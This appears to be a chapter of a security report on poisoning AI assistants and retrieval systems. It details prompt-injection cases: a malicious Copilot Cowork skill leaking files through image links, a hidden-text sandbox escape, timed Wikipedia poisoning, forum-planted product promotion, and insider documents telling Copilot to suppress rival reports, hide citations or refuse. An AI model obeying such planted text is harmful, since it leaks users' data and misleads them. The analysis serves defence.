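That product is Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that can read a user's work files, send email and post messages in Teams, Microsoft's chat program. Users can give it *skills*, text files that explain how to do a task. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes a victim who finds a skill online and uploads it. Five of the file's 81 lines are the attacker's. When the victim asks for a recap of the week's work, the agent loads the skill and follows those lines. It collects links that let anyone download the victim's recent files without signing in, then puts the links into the addresses of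 images in a Teams message.

Cowork normally requires approval before it sends a message, but not when the recipient is the user. As soon as the victim opened the message, Teams requested the images, which gave the attacker the links. Unlike the ChatGPT attack, this one could leak entire files.

The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials, but that is a small sample. An attack that works only 55% of the time would still succeed every time in about one of every 20 sets of five trials. The reported trials also used a skill, which is supposed to contain instructions, so uploading one from a stranger is a bit like installing a stranger's program. A model might be less likely to follow the same five lines in a supplier's report, although PromptArmor says the attack doesn't depend on where the injection comes from.

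The agent searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents with the more capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, selected than under the automatic setting, which switched between Opus 4.7 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6.

PromptArmor presented the problem as a risk of the product's design, not a specific bug, and its report mentions no fix from Microsoft. In PromptArmor's later report, *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*, a script bundled with an uploaded skill got around the *sandbox*, the closed environment where the agent runs code. The script could take commands from an attacker's server and send back emails and files, even after the user pressed stop. PromptArmor reported this on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated the problem.

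The ChatMate attack, which the security company Rubrik published in August 2026, also broke out of a sandbox, but started with an ordinary Word document. Fiehler (2026), in *Phantom Keystrokes*, explains that an employee uploads the document to Microsoft 365 Copilot for a routine task, and white-on-white text in it gets the assistant to run the attacker's code. The code takes full control of the sandbox, then uses a flaw in the surrounding cloud software to reach the underlying server, which has internet access. The attacker can then type prompts into the victim's session, with the victim's access to company data, and read the replies. Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, calls this *remote prompt execution*. Unlike AgentFlayer, whose instructions were fixed in advance, ChatMate lets the attacker read each answer before deciding what to ask next.

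Fiehler calls the attack "relatively easy", which is hard to reconcile with a chain that needed several separate exploits. Lahav also says that Copilot occasionally examined the disguised code and refused to run it.

Microsoft fixed the cloud flaw two months before Rubrik published the details. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), dated 9 June, rates it critical, credits Lahav and lists no known exploitation. The advisory covers the escape to the server and doesn't mention Copilot or hidden text. The head of Rubrik's research team discusses the finding in SiliconANGLE's *AI sandbox escape exposes gaps in enterprise assistant security* (2026), an interview segment that Rubrik sponsored. The article adds that the technique could apply to other assistants.

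All of these are demonstrations by companies that sell security products, and none reports a real victim. They are good evidence that the attacks were possible, but they don't show how often anyone tries such attacks.

### Limits on uploads and their costs

**Isolation** keeps one user's files out of other users' searches, and one customer's files out of another's. It prevents the false certificate from reaching the purchasing manager's colleagues. It also prevents useful files from being shared, so ten people may each upload the same handbook, and when the handbook changes, some of them keep getting answers from the old copy.

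Isolation doesn't protect a person who uploads a stranger's file, because the attack uses that person's own access. Isolation also has to cover the machines that run code, not just the search. According to Microsoft's advisory, the flaw behind ChatMate could give an attacker control of the server that ran the sandbox. If that kind of server also handles other people's sessions, a user could in principle harm them even if her file is kept separate from theirs.

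**Expiry** deletes an upload after a set time or at the end of a conversation. It suits one-off tasks such as summarising a report, and it reduces the number of forgotten files that can resurface later. However, users have to upload files again if they still need them, and they lose the source behind an old answer. Expiry would not have stopped AgentFlayer, which finished within a single reply. It would do more against a malicious skill, which stays in the user's OneDrive and can affect every later session. PromptArmor points out that users can schedule tasks like the weekly recap to run automatically, so the attack can repeat without anyone watching.

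**Review before wider use** means that a file stays in its original scope until somebody approves sharing it more widely. A support attachment, for instance, would stay with its ticket until a staff member approved adding it to the shared index. The reviewer should check the extracted text as well as the page, since they can differ, and should know who wrote the file as well as who uploaded it. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) recommends that an administrator approve all custom skills before anyone uses them, because Microsoft doesn't validate them.

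This takes staff time and delays useful documents. A company with thousands of attachments may have to leave most of them out of the index. A reviewer can spot an instruction that doesn't belong in an invoice, but may not know whether a supplier really holds a certificate. Finding out could mean contacting the auditor, which is probably worthwhile for a few important documents but impractical for the rest.

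**Narrower authority** limits what the assistant can do while an untrusted file is open. AgentFlayer needed ChatGPT to read the stranger's file, search the Drive and load an outside image in the same conversation. Blocking either the Drive search or the image load would have stopped the attack, even if the model had obeyed the hidden text. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, calls preventing exfiltration the biggest challenge in designing agents.

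But people often want to combine a stranger's file with their own data. The purchasing manager may want to know whether the supplier's new terms match the contract in her Drive, and an assistant that can't search the Drive can't tell her. She could upload the contract too, which takes more effort but exposes only that document rather than the whole Drive. Limiting what the assistant is allowed to do also doesn't solve the problem of the false certificate.

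Asking the user to approve each action is less restrictive, but it interrupts the work, and users who are busy or used to clicking yes might approve a harmful action. PromptArmor advises companies to forbid the "Don't ask again" option in Cowork. That wouldn't have stopped the skill attack, because Cowork didn't request approval for messages addressed to the user, and users had no setting to change this. To be useful, an approval request would also have to show the whole message, including its image addresses.

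Administrators can also block downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites so that the agent can't obtain the links that the skill attack leaked. Copilot can still use the content in its answers, but staff can view the files only in a browser and can't print them, sync them or open them in the Word and Excel apps.

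## Public wikis and shared notes

Almost anyone can change a Wikipedia article, and the change usually appears before other editors check it and correct any mistakes. This *open contribution* lets a stranger add text to any knowledge base that copies the wiki, without a recruiter or purchasing manager having to pass on a document.

Forums such as Reddit also accept text from strangers, but readers can't delete a false statement themselves, as they can on a wiki. They can reply, vote the post down or report it, but the post stays up unless its author or a moderator removes it. A RAG system may then retrieve the false post without the reply that refutes it.

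Company wikis and team notebooks resemble public wikis, but only people with accounts can edit them. The software usually records who changed what, which should deter some people from planting false information. But often nobody is responsible for checking recent changes, so a wrong figure on the expenses page may stay there until it causes trouble.

A RAG system can copy bad text from a public wiki if it reads the page before moderators remove the text. Moderators do remove a lot of it, often within minutes, but that doesn't keep it out of copies made earlier.

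### Half an hour on the page

Suppose a travel agency's assistant answers customers from a copy of a public travel wiki. A scammer edits the page on a small country to say that visitors must buy an entry permit from a particular website. An editor deletes the sentence 30 minutes later.

If bad text stays on the page for $r$ minutes, and the system copies the page every $T$ minutes at a moment the attacker can't predict, the chance that a copy includes the text is

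$$P = \frac{r}{T} \quad \text{for } r < T$$

and 1 if the text stays for $T$ minutes or longer. With removal after 30 minutes and one copy every 24 hours, the chance is about 2%.

If a copy includes the sentence, it keeps it until the next copy replaces it 24 hours later. A 2% chance of staying for 24 hours averages out to about half an hour, the same time the sentence spent on the wiki. If the agency copies the page less often, the sentence is less likely to be copied but stays longer when it is. However, if the scammer knows when the agency copies the page, the chance approaches 100%, and a sentence that is online for one minute can stay in the assistant's index for a day.

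Thirty minutes is also a generous assumption about moderators. Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, used 18 months of English Wikipedia edits, up to June 2022, to estimate how long editors took to undo bad ones. Editors undid half within about five minutes, but 32% lasted more than an hour and about 10% lasted more than a day.

Most of the chance that a bad edit enters the index comes from edits that are removed slowly. With daily copying, an edit that lasts more than a day is certain to enter, so the 10% of edits that last that long contribute 10 percentage points. The 22% that last between an hour and a day add between 1 and 22 points. The chance for a typical mix of bad edits is therefore between about 11% and 33%, not 2%. Carlini and colleagues use an average removal time of 2.5 hours, which gives about 10%. That looks slightly low given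 their own distribution of removal times.

Even these figures include only edits that somebody eventually noticed. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov describe the Zhemao hoaxes, hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that a single editor wrote on Chinese Wikipedia and that nobody uncovered for over a decade. Any system that copied Chinese Wikipedia in those years, on any schedule, would have copied the hoaxes too.

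### Timing an edit to a snapshot

Many projects that use Wikipedia download a snapshot, called a dump, rather than copying the live site. Lewis and colleagues did this for the first RAG system. When Carlini and colleagues studied the process in 2022, Wikipedia made its English snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs copied the articles in a fixed order over nearly a day, and Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, published their progress live.

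Because the programs kept a steady pace, an attacker could predict when they would reach a given article. If the previous snapshot started at $t_{0,\text{prev}}$ and reached article $i$ at $t_{i,\text{prev}}$, and the current one starts at $t_0$, the predicted time is

$$\hat{t}_i = t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Most predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes. An attacker needs to edit before the snapshot, but late enough that editors have little time to undo the change. Carlini and colleagues looked for the best timing and concluded that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, "absent any other defensive measures".

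Nobody could realistically edit hundreds of thousands of articles at the right moments, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive addresses. The 6.5% is more useful as the average chance that an attempt to falsify one article succeeds. It seems low for an attack with a known copying time partly because the prediction can be off by half an hour, while editors often respond within five minutes. The estimate is also deliberately cautious, since the researchers counted an edit only if it was made before the earliest time the program could have copied the article and survived until the latest. By comparison, an untimed edit that lasts 2.5 hours has about a 0.7% chance of being in any particular snapshot.

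Of the 35 other, smaller language editions in the analysis, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, mostly because their snapshots were more predictable. Estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits themselves and reported the weakness to Wikimedia, which acknowledged it.

They were concerned with text for training models, where a poisoned snapshot can affect every model trained on it. A RAG operator can remove the bad text by loading a newer snapshot, but an index built from one snapshot and never updated would keep the text indefinitely.

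### What reviewers notice

How long a planted passage survives depends partly on whether it looks odd. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) describes an attack that makes the planted passage look normal. It takes the passage that ranks first for the target question, changes some of the words, and has a language model add a sentence containing the false answer. A limit on perplexity keeps the text fluent. On a collection of 361,000 Natural Questions passages, with one planted passage per question, the attack reached the top ten results for 85% of questions. Llama 2, a model from 2023, endorsed the false answer for 58%.

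Qian then asked three volunteers with Wikipedia editing experience to judge whether each of 150 planted passages, formatted as Wikipedia paragraphs, would survive the first check of a new page. The passages came from three attacks, 50 from each. The volunteers expected 78% of SilentRetrieval's passages to survive, compared with 34% of PoisonedRAG's and 12% of those from a 2023 method not designed to produce fluent text.

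Qian calls this result suggestive, not evidence that anyone could get such passages into Wikipedia. Three volunteers may not resemble the people who patrol new pages. The study also left out the author's account and editing history, the surrounding page, and possible later review by other editors. Because the volunteers saw no genuine passages, the 78% has no baseline. If they would also have rejected a fifth of genuine passages, SilentRetrieval's passages would have done as well as those.

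The 34% may also make PoisonedRAG look weaker than it is. The version Qian tested had an average perplexity of 412.6, about six times the figure Chang and colleagues measured for their version. The volunteers may therefore have judged much clumsier text than the GPT-4 prose in the original experiments.

A larger test did include genuine passages, and had ten people with research experience in language technology rate 600 passages. By their combined ratings, 14.7% of SilentRetrieval's passages were suspicious, compared with 7.3% of the genuine ones. The difference was not quite statistically significant ($p \approx 0.064$), but with only 150 passages of each kind, the test could easily have missed a real one. The raters also judged whether a passage looked factual, not whether it was true. A Wikipedia editor comparing the old and new versions of an article might do better, because a changed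 name or date is easier to notice next to the old one.

### Forum posts in research reports

The evidence on forums comes mostly from *deep-research agents*, which split a question into many web searches and write a report from what they find. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov ran 176 questions through three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions covered 11 subjects, such as cancelling an internet contract or finding brunch in Detroit. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved came from sites where users write the content. The systems also often retrieved the same pages for differently worded questions. OmniThink, for example, retrieved one YouTube page for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners.

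An attacker can therefore choose a page that comes up often and add a comment to it, without knowing exactly what anyone will ask. To test this without misleading the public, the researchers intercepted the search results on their way to the system. Whenever a chosen page came up, they added about 13 words promoting a made-up product or business.

| System | Runs in which the altered page came up | Reports naming the fake product, all runs | Reports naming it when the page came up |
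|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 22% | 38% |

The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cite the planted text. According to its results table, those figures are the share of reports that name the product when the altered page was retrieved. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports named the product.

The researchers put the 13 words in the *snippet*, the short extract that a search engine shows under each result. This greatly helps the attacker, because a real search engine decides which words of a long thread to show. The researchers also chose their target pages from those each system had already retrieved for the same questions, which an outsider could only approximate by running similar searches. In a separate test, they gave the systems whole Reddit threads from up to three target pages, with about 130 words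 of planted text at the end. Between 18% and 31% of all reports still named the product, so the attack doesn't depend on the snippet.

Results varied widely by subject. When the altered page was retrieved, Co-STORM recommended the fake brunch restaurant in 89% of reports but the fake cryptocurrency in only 30%. For questions about weight-loss supplements, the systems never retrieved the altered page, because they rarely retrieved the same forum page twice. In a later test with 460 questions about supplements and largely unapproved medical substances, Co-STORM recommended an invented compound 10% of the time.

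All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the numbers may not hold for current products. The researchers couldn't attack commercial systems without posting false claims on the real web, but they counted the sources those systems cited. Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from user-written sites and OpenAI's equivalent took 0.4%, so a forum post probably influences some products much less than others.

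The study also didn't test whether a planted comment would survive moderation, or how search results change over time. It provides little evidence about wikis, since Reddit supplied more than half of the user-written pages, while Wikipedia and four other sites together supplied less than a tenth. There is some sign that people are trying to plant such comments. After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of Reddit communities about supplements acknowledged such attempts, and one community changed its moderation practices, according to a June 2026 report by the news site 404 Media that the paper cites.

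Comments often survive when text is extracted from web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) replaced real comments with planted ones in stored copies of web pages and tracked them through the steps that prepare training data. Text extraction kept 72% of the planted comments, but quality and language filters then removed most of the pages. Since only 3.4% of web pages had comments, about 0.13% of all pages would end up as poisoned training documents. An operator who deliberately indexes a forum has no reason to apply most of those filters, so a RAG system would probably keep a share closer to 72%. Like the deep-research experiments, this one did not test whether moderators would remove the planted text.

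### Planting links for unknown questions

A scammer who wants visitors to a website doesn't much care which question brings them. In *Glue pizza and eat rocks*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) attacked knowledge bases that anyone can contribute to. They needed access to the search component but didn't need to know users' questions. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to links in *POISONCRAFT*, where the system still answers the question but also recommends the attacker's website.

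Each planted text includes a recommendation of the link, a few common words, and a string of tokens that a program selects to match many different questions. The attacker prepares these texts using sample questions like those users might ask. With GPT-4o-mini and five retrieved passages, the link appeared in 32% of answers on Natural Questions and 96% on HotpotQA, whose questions are more alike.

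This took far more planted texts than PoisonedRAG's five per question. They amounted to 0.5% of the knowledge base, or about 13,000 for Natural Questions and 26,000 for HotpotQA. Shao and colleagues say the attack requires no knowledge of users' questions or their subjects, but they took the attacker's sample from the same benchmark as the test questions. The attacker therefore knew more than an outsider, who would have to guess what kind of questions people ask.

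The attack also relied on the selected tokens, without which the search almost never retrieved the planted texts. When the researchers tried texts prepared for one search component on OpenAI's, a planted text appeared in the top 50 results for only 3% to 6% of questions. Editors of a well-run wiki would soon remove thousands of pages containing a strange string of words, so the attack seems better suited to a large, unmoderated collection.

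### When deletion helps the attacker

An attacker can benefit from deleting a page if the index keeps a copy. *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app*, a 2024 report by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an open-source chatbot that answers questions about Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data tasks. The chatbot's index included official documentation, Stack Overflow threads, and discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs.

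Ask Astro had no process for removing a document from the index once the original was gone. An attacker who knew the schedule could use several fake accounts to post a whole discussion just before the system copied the forum and delete it just after. Moderators would have nothing to find, but the chatbot would keep using the discussion as a source. Unlike in the earlier calculation, the next copy would not clear the bad text, so one successful attempt would last until somebody inspected the index. Trail of Bits rated this the most serious of its four findings.

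The audit also found that commenters could forge other people's posts. Ask Astro combined each GitHub discussion into a single text, with the author's name and the date included as ordinary words. A commenter who imitated that layout could add what looked like a new discussion written by the company's staff. A separate fault in the clean-up code let a commenter hide everything earlier in a thread. The developers fixed these flaws. Until then, the forgery would have defeated the sensible precaution of trusting posts by staff more than posts by strangers. For that precaution to work, the system has to receive the author's name separately from the text the author controls.

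### Shared notes and chat

Inside an organisation, the attacker needs an account, but the other conditions can be easier to meet. If nobody reads a page for three months, text planted there stays in place for the system to copy at any point in that period, so the attacker doesn't have to time the edit. The attacker may also know what colleagues ask about and which page they rely on.

Attackers can also plant instructions in chat messages that hardly anyone sees. In August 2024, PromptArmor described an attack on Slack AI, an assistant that answers questions from a company's Slack messages. The attacker posted an instruction in a public channel, which could have no other members. When a colleague asked Slack AI for a secret key she had stored in a private channel that the attacker couldn't access, the search could return both messages. The assistant then followed the instruction and showed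 her a link whose address contained the key, and clicking it sent the key to the attacker. Slack said it had patched the problem, but the Copilot Cowork attack of 2026 also hid data in web addresses within a workplace chat.

Moderation wouldn't have helped much here, because the search could find the message even if no human ever read it.

### Controls and their costs

The easiest change is to copy pages at unpredictable times. This lowers the attacker's chance of success from nearly 1 to $r/T$ without making the index more out of date on average. An operator who relies on someone else's snapshots can't make this change alone, and unpredictable timing doesn't keep out malicious text that moderators miss.

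**Delayed indexing** gives moderators time to correct bad edits. The system copies a page, waits a day, and applies any corrections made in the meantime before indexing it. By Carlini and colleagues' figures, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. They advise accepting changes made during the delay only from trusted moderators, because an attacker could otherwise use that time to delete true statements. If the system also checks that a forum post still exists after the delay, the post-and-delete attack on Ask Astro no longer works.

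The delay also holds back good edits. The travel agency's assistant would receive news of a border closure a day late, along with corrections to any errors that had already got through. An operator could exempt urgent subjects from the delay, but those are also good targets for an attacker.

Some wikis let trusted editors mark a version of a page as reviewed, and an operator can index **reviewed revisions only**. This keeps out any edit that a reviewer would reject, however well the attacker times it. But new pages may wait a long time for a volunteer, and obscure subjects may never get one, so the index becomes less current and less complete. Reviewers who check mainly for vandalism may also approve fluent falsehoods, and could approve many if they perform like Qian's volunteers.

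**Edit-history signals** are less strict. A system can give less weight to a sentence from a day-old account, or more weight to one that has survived later edits by other people. Forum votes can be used in a similar way, and Ask Astro skipped Stack Overflow answers with a score of zero or lower. These signals disadvantage newcomers, since a specialist who joins a wiki to correct one error looks much like a vandal with a new account. Patient attackers can build up a good record, as the Zhemao hoaxer presumably did, or use several accounts to support each other, which also makes it hard to count independent authors.

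**Page protection** lets only established or approved accounts edit certain wiki pages. A company could restrict its parental leave page to the HR department. Other staff would then have to ask HR to correct mistakes, so the page may stay wrong for longer. Protection also helps a RAG system less than it helps human readers. People looking for the leave policy may go straight to the official page, but the system's search ranks passages from every page, and an employee can still create a new one called "Parental leave: latest changes". To benefit from protection, the system would have to rank protected pages above unprotected ones when both are relevant.

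An operator can also exclude user-written sites. When Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov blocked eight such sites in Co-STORM, the number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, but an automatic quality score only fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They still describe blocking as harmful to quality, arguing that the score doesn't capture the value of first-hand experience. That is plausible for a question about how to cancel an internet contract, because people who have tried may know things that aren't on the company's website. For a question about the dose of a medicine, leaving out forum posts might not make the answer worse.

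Whatever content an operator includes, Trail of Bits recommends promptly updating the index whenever source content is deleted or corrected. It also advises having people review the index itself, because forum moderators may have different goals from the operator. A moderator might keep an outdated answer because the discussion is still interesting, but a support chatbot would repeat it to customers as current advice.

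## Employees who write to synced workplace repositories

Many employees can save files to their company's shared drive. Anyone with that access can often get text into the answers of the company's AI assistant, because files on the drive sync to the assistant automatically, without anyone having to choose or approve them.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested attacks of this kind on the 2024 version of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Some depend on a document's wording, and others on how long the index takes to update after someone changes or deletes a file. That delay varies with how the assistant is connected to the store.

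### What a connector copies

Microsoft has more than 100 ready-made connectors for stores such as Google Drive, Salesforce and the wiki software Confluence. Its *Connectors overview* divides them into two types. A *synced connector* copies documents into an index for the whole organisation, while a *federated connector* searches the original store whenever somebody asks a question, without copying documents. Google Cloud offers a similar choice for Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace assistant.

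When a company connects its wiki to Copilot with a synced connector, the connector copies each page's text, metadata such as the title and web address, and an *access control list* of who may open the page. The list allows the search to leave out every page the person asking isn't allowed to read, which is called *permission trimming*. According to Microsoft, an administrator can also make everything from a source visible to the whole organisation.

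Access control lists often name groups instead of people, so the system also needs a record of who belongs to each group. Gemini Enterprise copies that record separately, on a schedule that can range from every 30 minutes to every seven days. An employee who leaves the finance team might therefore keep getting answers from finance pages until the system next copies the record.

Copilot automatically indexes files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, without a connector. Microsoft adds new files to the index daily if they are on a site that at least two people can open. Edits to files already in the index take effect immediately, so changing an existing report may be quicker than planting a new one. A file shared through a link that works for the whole company enters only the personal indexes of people who open the link, not the company-wide index.

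Microsoft's workplace search ranks results by how well they match the question, how recent they are and who is asking. Favoring recent results helps a current policy outrank an old one, but it may also help a new false report outrank an older true one.

### Deleted text can outlast the file

Copying a whole store takes time, so connectors often run *incremental* syncs, which pick up only new and changed items. Gemini Enterprise runs one every three hours by default. An incremental sync doesn't pick up deletions, so a deleted document's copy stays in the index until the next *full* sync. Administrators can schedule full syncs of documents at intervals from three hours to seven days.

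An employee could therefore use the same post-and-delete attack that threatened Ask Astro, posting a document just before an incremental sync and deleting it just after. On the slowest schedule, the assistant could keep using the text for up to a week, even if the document existed for only a few minutes.

Microsoft describes the same gap in its synced connectors. A connector that a company builds itself may keep deleted text even longer. Microsoft's *Full refresh of custom connectors datasource* (2025) announces a planned feature that would remove deleted items during a full sync. Without it, the company has to remove them from the index with separate commands.

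Permission changes used to wait for a full sync too. Microsoft's *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025) lists one full sync a day as the usual default and July 2026 as the release date for more frequent permission updates. In a May 2026 comparison of Copilot with its rivals, Microsoft noted that the sync connectors of ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise apply SharePoint permissions as of the last sync. Copilot's synced connectors presumably have the same limitation when they copy from another company's store.

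Federated connectors search the original store, so they avoid stale copies. They have become more common. They became generally available for Copilot in late April 2026, according to itelio's *Introducing Federated Copilot Connectors*, a copy of Microsoft's notice. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise* (2026) release notes list new federated connections to Jira Data Center, Confluence Data Center, HubSpot and ServiceNow in June. Google warns that search quality may be lower without an index. Federated search also doesn't protect against a false document that its author leaves in place.

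### Many writers and many readers

Companies set up shared repositories so that colleagues can add documents and find each other's work. If all 40 members of a sales team can read and edit the team's site, each of them can add text that the other 39 can read. People who browse the site usually pick a file from a list and can see who wrote it, but when they ask an AI assistant, the search selects the passages and they may look only at the answer.

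Topedia's *Self-Serve Sync Connectors in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat (Preview)* describes connectors that employees set up for themselves. Only the employee who sets up a connector can retrieve the content it copies. But the Confluence version also copies recent pages from shared spaces, so colleagues can presumably still add text that affects the employee's answers.

### A false sales report

RoyChowdhury and colleagues set their example in an invented company that sells fleece jackets. Alice, a regional sales manager, writes a true report that sales in her region are rising and that the company plans to expand there. Bob, the executive sales director, asks Copilot about those sales before making a decision. Eve, a saleswoman in Alice's division, wants to undermine the company's business in the region. She saves a report claiming that sales are falling and the company should shut down its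 operations there, and shares it with Alice and Bob. She doesn't need access to any of Bob's other files.

The false report was not enough by itself. Copilot summarised both reports, named both authors and linked to both files. Bob could see that the reports contradicted each other, and any investigation would have led to Eve. A single false passage often succeeded in the PoisonedRAG experiments, but each of those questions could be answered with one short fact. A model has more opportunity to report a disagreement when the user requests an overview.

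**Suppressing other documents.** Eve added a sentence claiming that her report took precedence over all others. Copilot then answered from her report alone and didn't mention Alice's. The sentence worked equally well at the beginning, middle or end. The researchers tried several wordings, including one that dismissed other information as outdated, much as CorruptRAG does.

Copilot still linked to Eve's report, which let Bob find out who wrote it, so Eve added a request not to cite the document, supposedly for privacy reasons. Copilot then repeated her claims without naming a source. Bob had to either trust the answer or routinely reject answers without citations.

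Eve can also cause refusals by labeling her report confidential and forbidding anyone to share it. When she did, Copilot refused to answer Bob's question at all, even though Alice's report had no such label. The paper attributes this partly to a content filter and partly to the model treating everything in the prompt as confidential, but it doesn't establish which caused the refusal.

Eve waited until Copilot had indexed her report, then deleted it. For a short time, Copilot kept answering from the deleted text, but its link to the source led to an error page, so Bob couldn't check it. The researchers say he also couldn't identify the attacker, although an administrator with access to the right logs might be able to.

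**Exposing briefly mis-shared data.** Somebody accidentally gives the wrong people access to a confidential document, then corrects the mistake before anyone opens it. If Copilot indexed the document in the meantime, it can still reveal the contents to someone who asks. The attacker doesn't need to plant any text. The researchers report timings only for deleted files and deleted text, so their evidence is weaker for cases where the owner withdraws access but keeps the file.

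Eve can also combine these attacks. Suppose Bob asks about sales, receives her false claims and puts them in a planning document. Eve then deletes her report. The claims are now in a document written by a senior colleague who didn't mean to deceive anyone, and Copilot can retrieve it for the next person who asks. If the planning document also contains the text that suppresses citations, that person won't see Bob's name. The researchers confirmed that they could combine document suppression with deletion, but they didn't measure how far a false claim would spread through a real company.

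The paper prints Copilot's replies as dialogues, but they don't look like exact transcripts. Some mix sales figures from the two reports, and one names Alice as the author of the deleted report while linking to Eve's file. If Copilot did credit Alice, that error would be worse than a missing citation, but it may be an editing mistake in the paper.

### How quickly the attacks worked

To time the attacks, the researchers filled a SharePoint drive with documents based on HotpotQA and added malicious ones. They then asked Copilot the same question repeatedly until its answer changed. The table shows how long this took after they created the malicious documents.

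| Attack | 100 benign, 1 malicious | 100 benign, 10 malicious | 500 benign, 5 malicious | 500 benign, 50 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress other documents | 74 s | 84 s | 336 s | 406 s |
| Suppress citations | 213 s | 262 s | 623 s | 687 s |
| Cause refusals | 284 s | 374 s | 672 s | 712 s |
| Suppress citations, with other documents already suppressed | 38 s | 43 s | 87 s | 107 s |
| Cause refusals, with other documents already suppressed | 57 s | 62 s | 104 s | 138 s |

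These figures measure how long each attack took to work, not how often it worked. Adding more malicious documents slowed the attacks, as did halving the number of related documents the attacker could open.

The researchers attribute the longer delays to the number of documents Copilot had to index and retrieve. But if they uploaded the benign and malicious documents together, some of the delay may have come from indexing the whole batch. A single file added to an established drive might take effect sooner.

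All of these delays are under 12 minutes, but Microsoft now says it adds new shared files to its index daily. Copilot may have had a faster way to find new files, or Microsoft may have changed the process since 2024. Either way, the timings are a poor guide to how quickly an attack would work today.

The researchers also measured how long Copilot could use material after somebody deleted it:

| What was deleted | Time it stayed usable in chat answers |
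|---|---|
| Malicious file | 42 s |
| Malicious text, but not the file | 74 s |
| Benign file | 164 s |
| Benign text, but not the file | 183 s |

After a file was deleted, Copilot could still repeat its contents in chat for a while but couldn't use them to write a new document. To spread a false claim further, Bob would have to paste the chat answer into a document himself, or have Copilot write the document before Eve deleted her report.

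A 42-second window is hard to exploit because Eve would have to know almost exactly when Bob was going to ask his question, as she might if they were in the same meeting. With a synced connector, the index could keep a deleted document for three days until the next full sync, which would make the window about 6,000 times as long. That estimate comes from Google's published sync schedules, not from an attack on Gemini Enterprise.

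### Could Eve just lie to Bob?

An insider can mislead colleagues without an AI assistant. Eve could give Bob false figures by email or in a meeting, and if she can edit Alice's report, she could change it directly.

This objection is partly right. The assistant doesn't give Eve permission to write anywhere new, and the text she plants in these attacks doesn't let her read files that are closed to her. Bob can still open Alice's report or phone her, and he probably would before shutting down a region's operations. The company also knows who Eve is and can fire her if it finds out what she did, which should deter many insiders.

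But an email reaches only the people Eve sends it to and anyone they forward it to. A planted report can affect anyone who is allowed to read it and asks the AI system about the subject, including colleagues she has never met. They don't have to open the file or know that it exists, and they receive the false claim when they are looking for an answer.

The assistant can also make the claim more believable. Bob might wonder why a junior saleswoman is emailing him regional sales figures, but he may not question the same figures when they come from the company's own software. Permiso, a security company that tested planted instructions in Copilot's email summaries, argues that users treat the assistant's output as "system-generated" even when an attacker has influenced it. That seems plausible, though RoyChowdhury and colleagues didn't test how real executives would react. If Eve also suppresses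 the citation, Bob won't see the author's name, which might have made him suspicious.

Eve can also keep Alice's report out of Copilot's answer without permission to delete it. Bob would see both reports in a shared folder, but Copilot shows him only Eve's because it follows her instruction. This makes Copilot a confused deputy, since Eve is using its control over what Bob sees.

The objection is therefore strongest for large decisions, which people usually check, and weaker for routine questions, such as those about a discount limit or a delivery date. Employees ask an assistant such questions to avoid looking up the answer themselves, so a false answer could go unnoticed for some time.

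### What Microsoft has changed since 2024

Microsoft contacted the team after a presentation at the DEF CON security conference, according to Mandy (2024), who summarised the work for Symmetry Systems. One of the researchers runs Symmetry Systems, which sells data security tools.

Microsoft now says Copilot has several protections, including classifiers that look for planted instructions and a requirement that a user initiate or approve actions such as sending an email. The classifiers could stop Eve's attacks if they recognised her instructions, but the approval requirement wouldn't, because her attacks only change an answer.

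Microsoft says Copilot ignores planted instructions when it detects them in a document. Defender, Microsoft's security software, can also show a company's security team which SharePoint file contained them. The risk of being traced may deter insiders more than the blocking does, because a failed attempt can now lead investigators to the file and probably to the person who saved it.

Microsoft also reports that, in multiple cases, it could no longer reproduce previously reported injection behaviours in Copilot. That is encouraging, but the report is too general to show whether the ConfusedPilot attacks still work.

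Malicious instructions are difficult to detect in a workplace because many legitimate documents also contain instructions. RoyChowdhury and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Copilot to summarise last season's sales by following a tutorial in the company's files. A system that ignored every instruction in a retrieved document couldn't do this.

Eve could also describe Alice's figures as provisional and present her own as the corrected version, without giving any instructions. This is close to how CorruptRAG works. A classifier trained to find commands could easily miss such a report, as Rai's detector missed nearly all of the PoisonedRAG passages. The new report could work better than Eve's original false one because it gives Copilot a reason to prefer it to Alice's. But Bob might still see both reports and ask Alice whether she had really revised her figures.

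Some newer protections don't cover this route. Microsoft's *Prompt injection protection for email* (2026) describes screening email for malicious text, but a file that a malicious employee saves directly to SharePoint doesn't pass through the mail system. Later attacks such as EchoLeak on Copilot and GeminiJack on Gemini Enterprise used text from outside the company, so they don't show how well current products handle a malicious employee.

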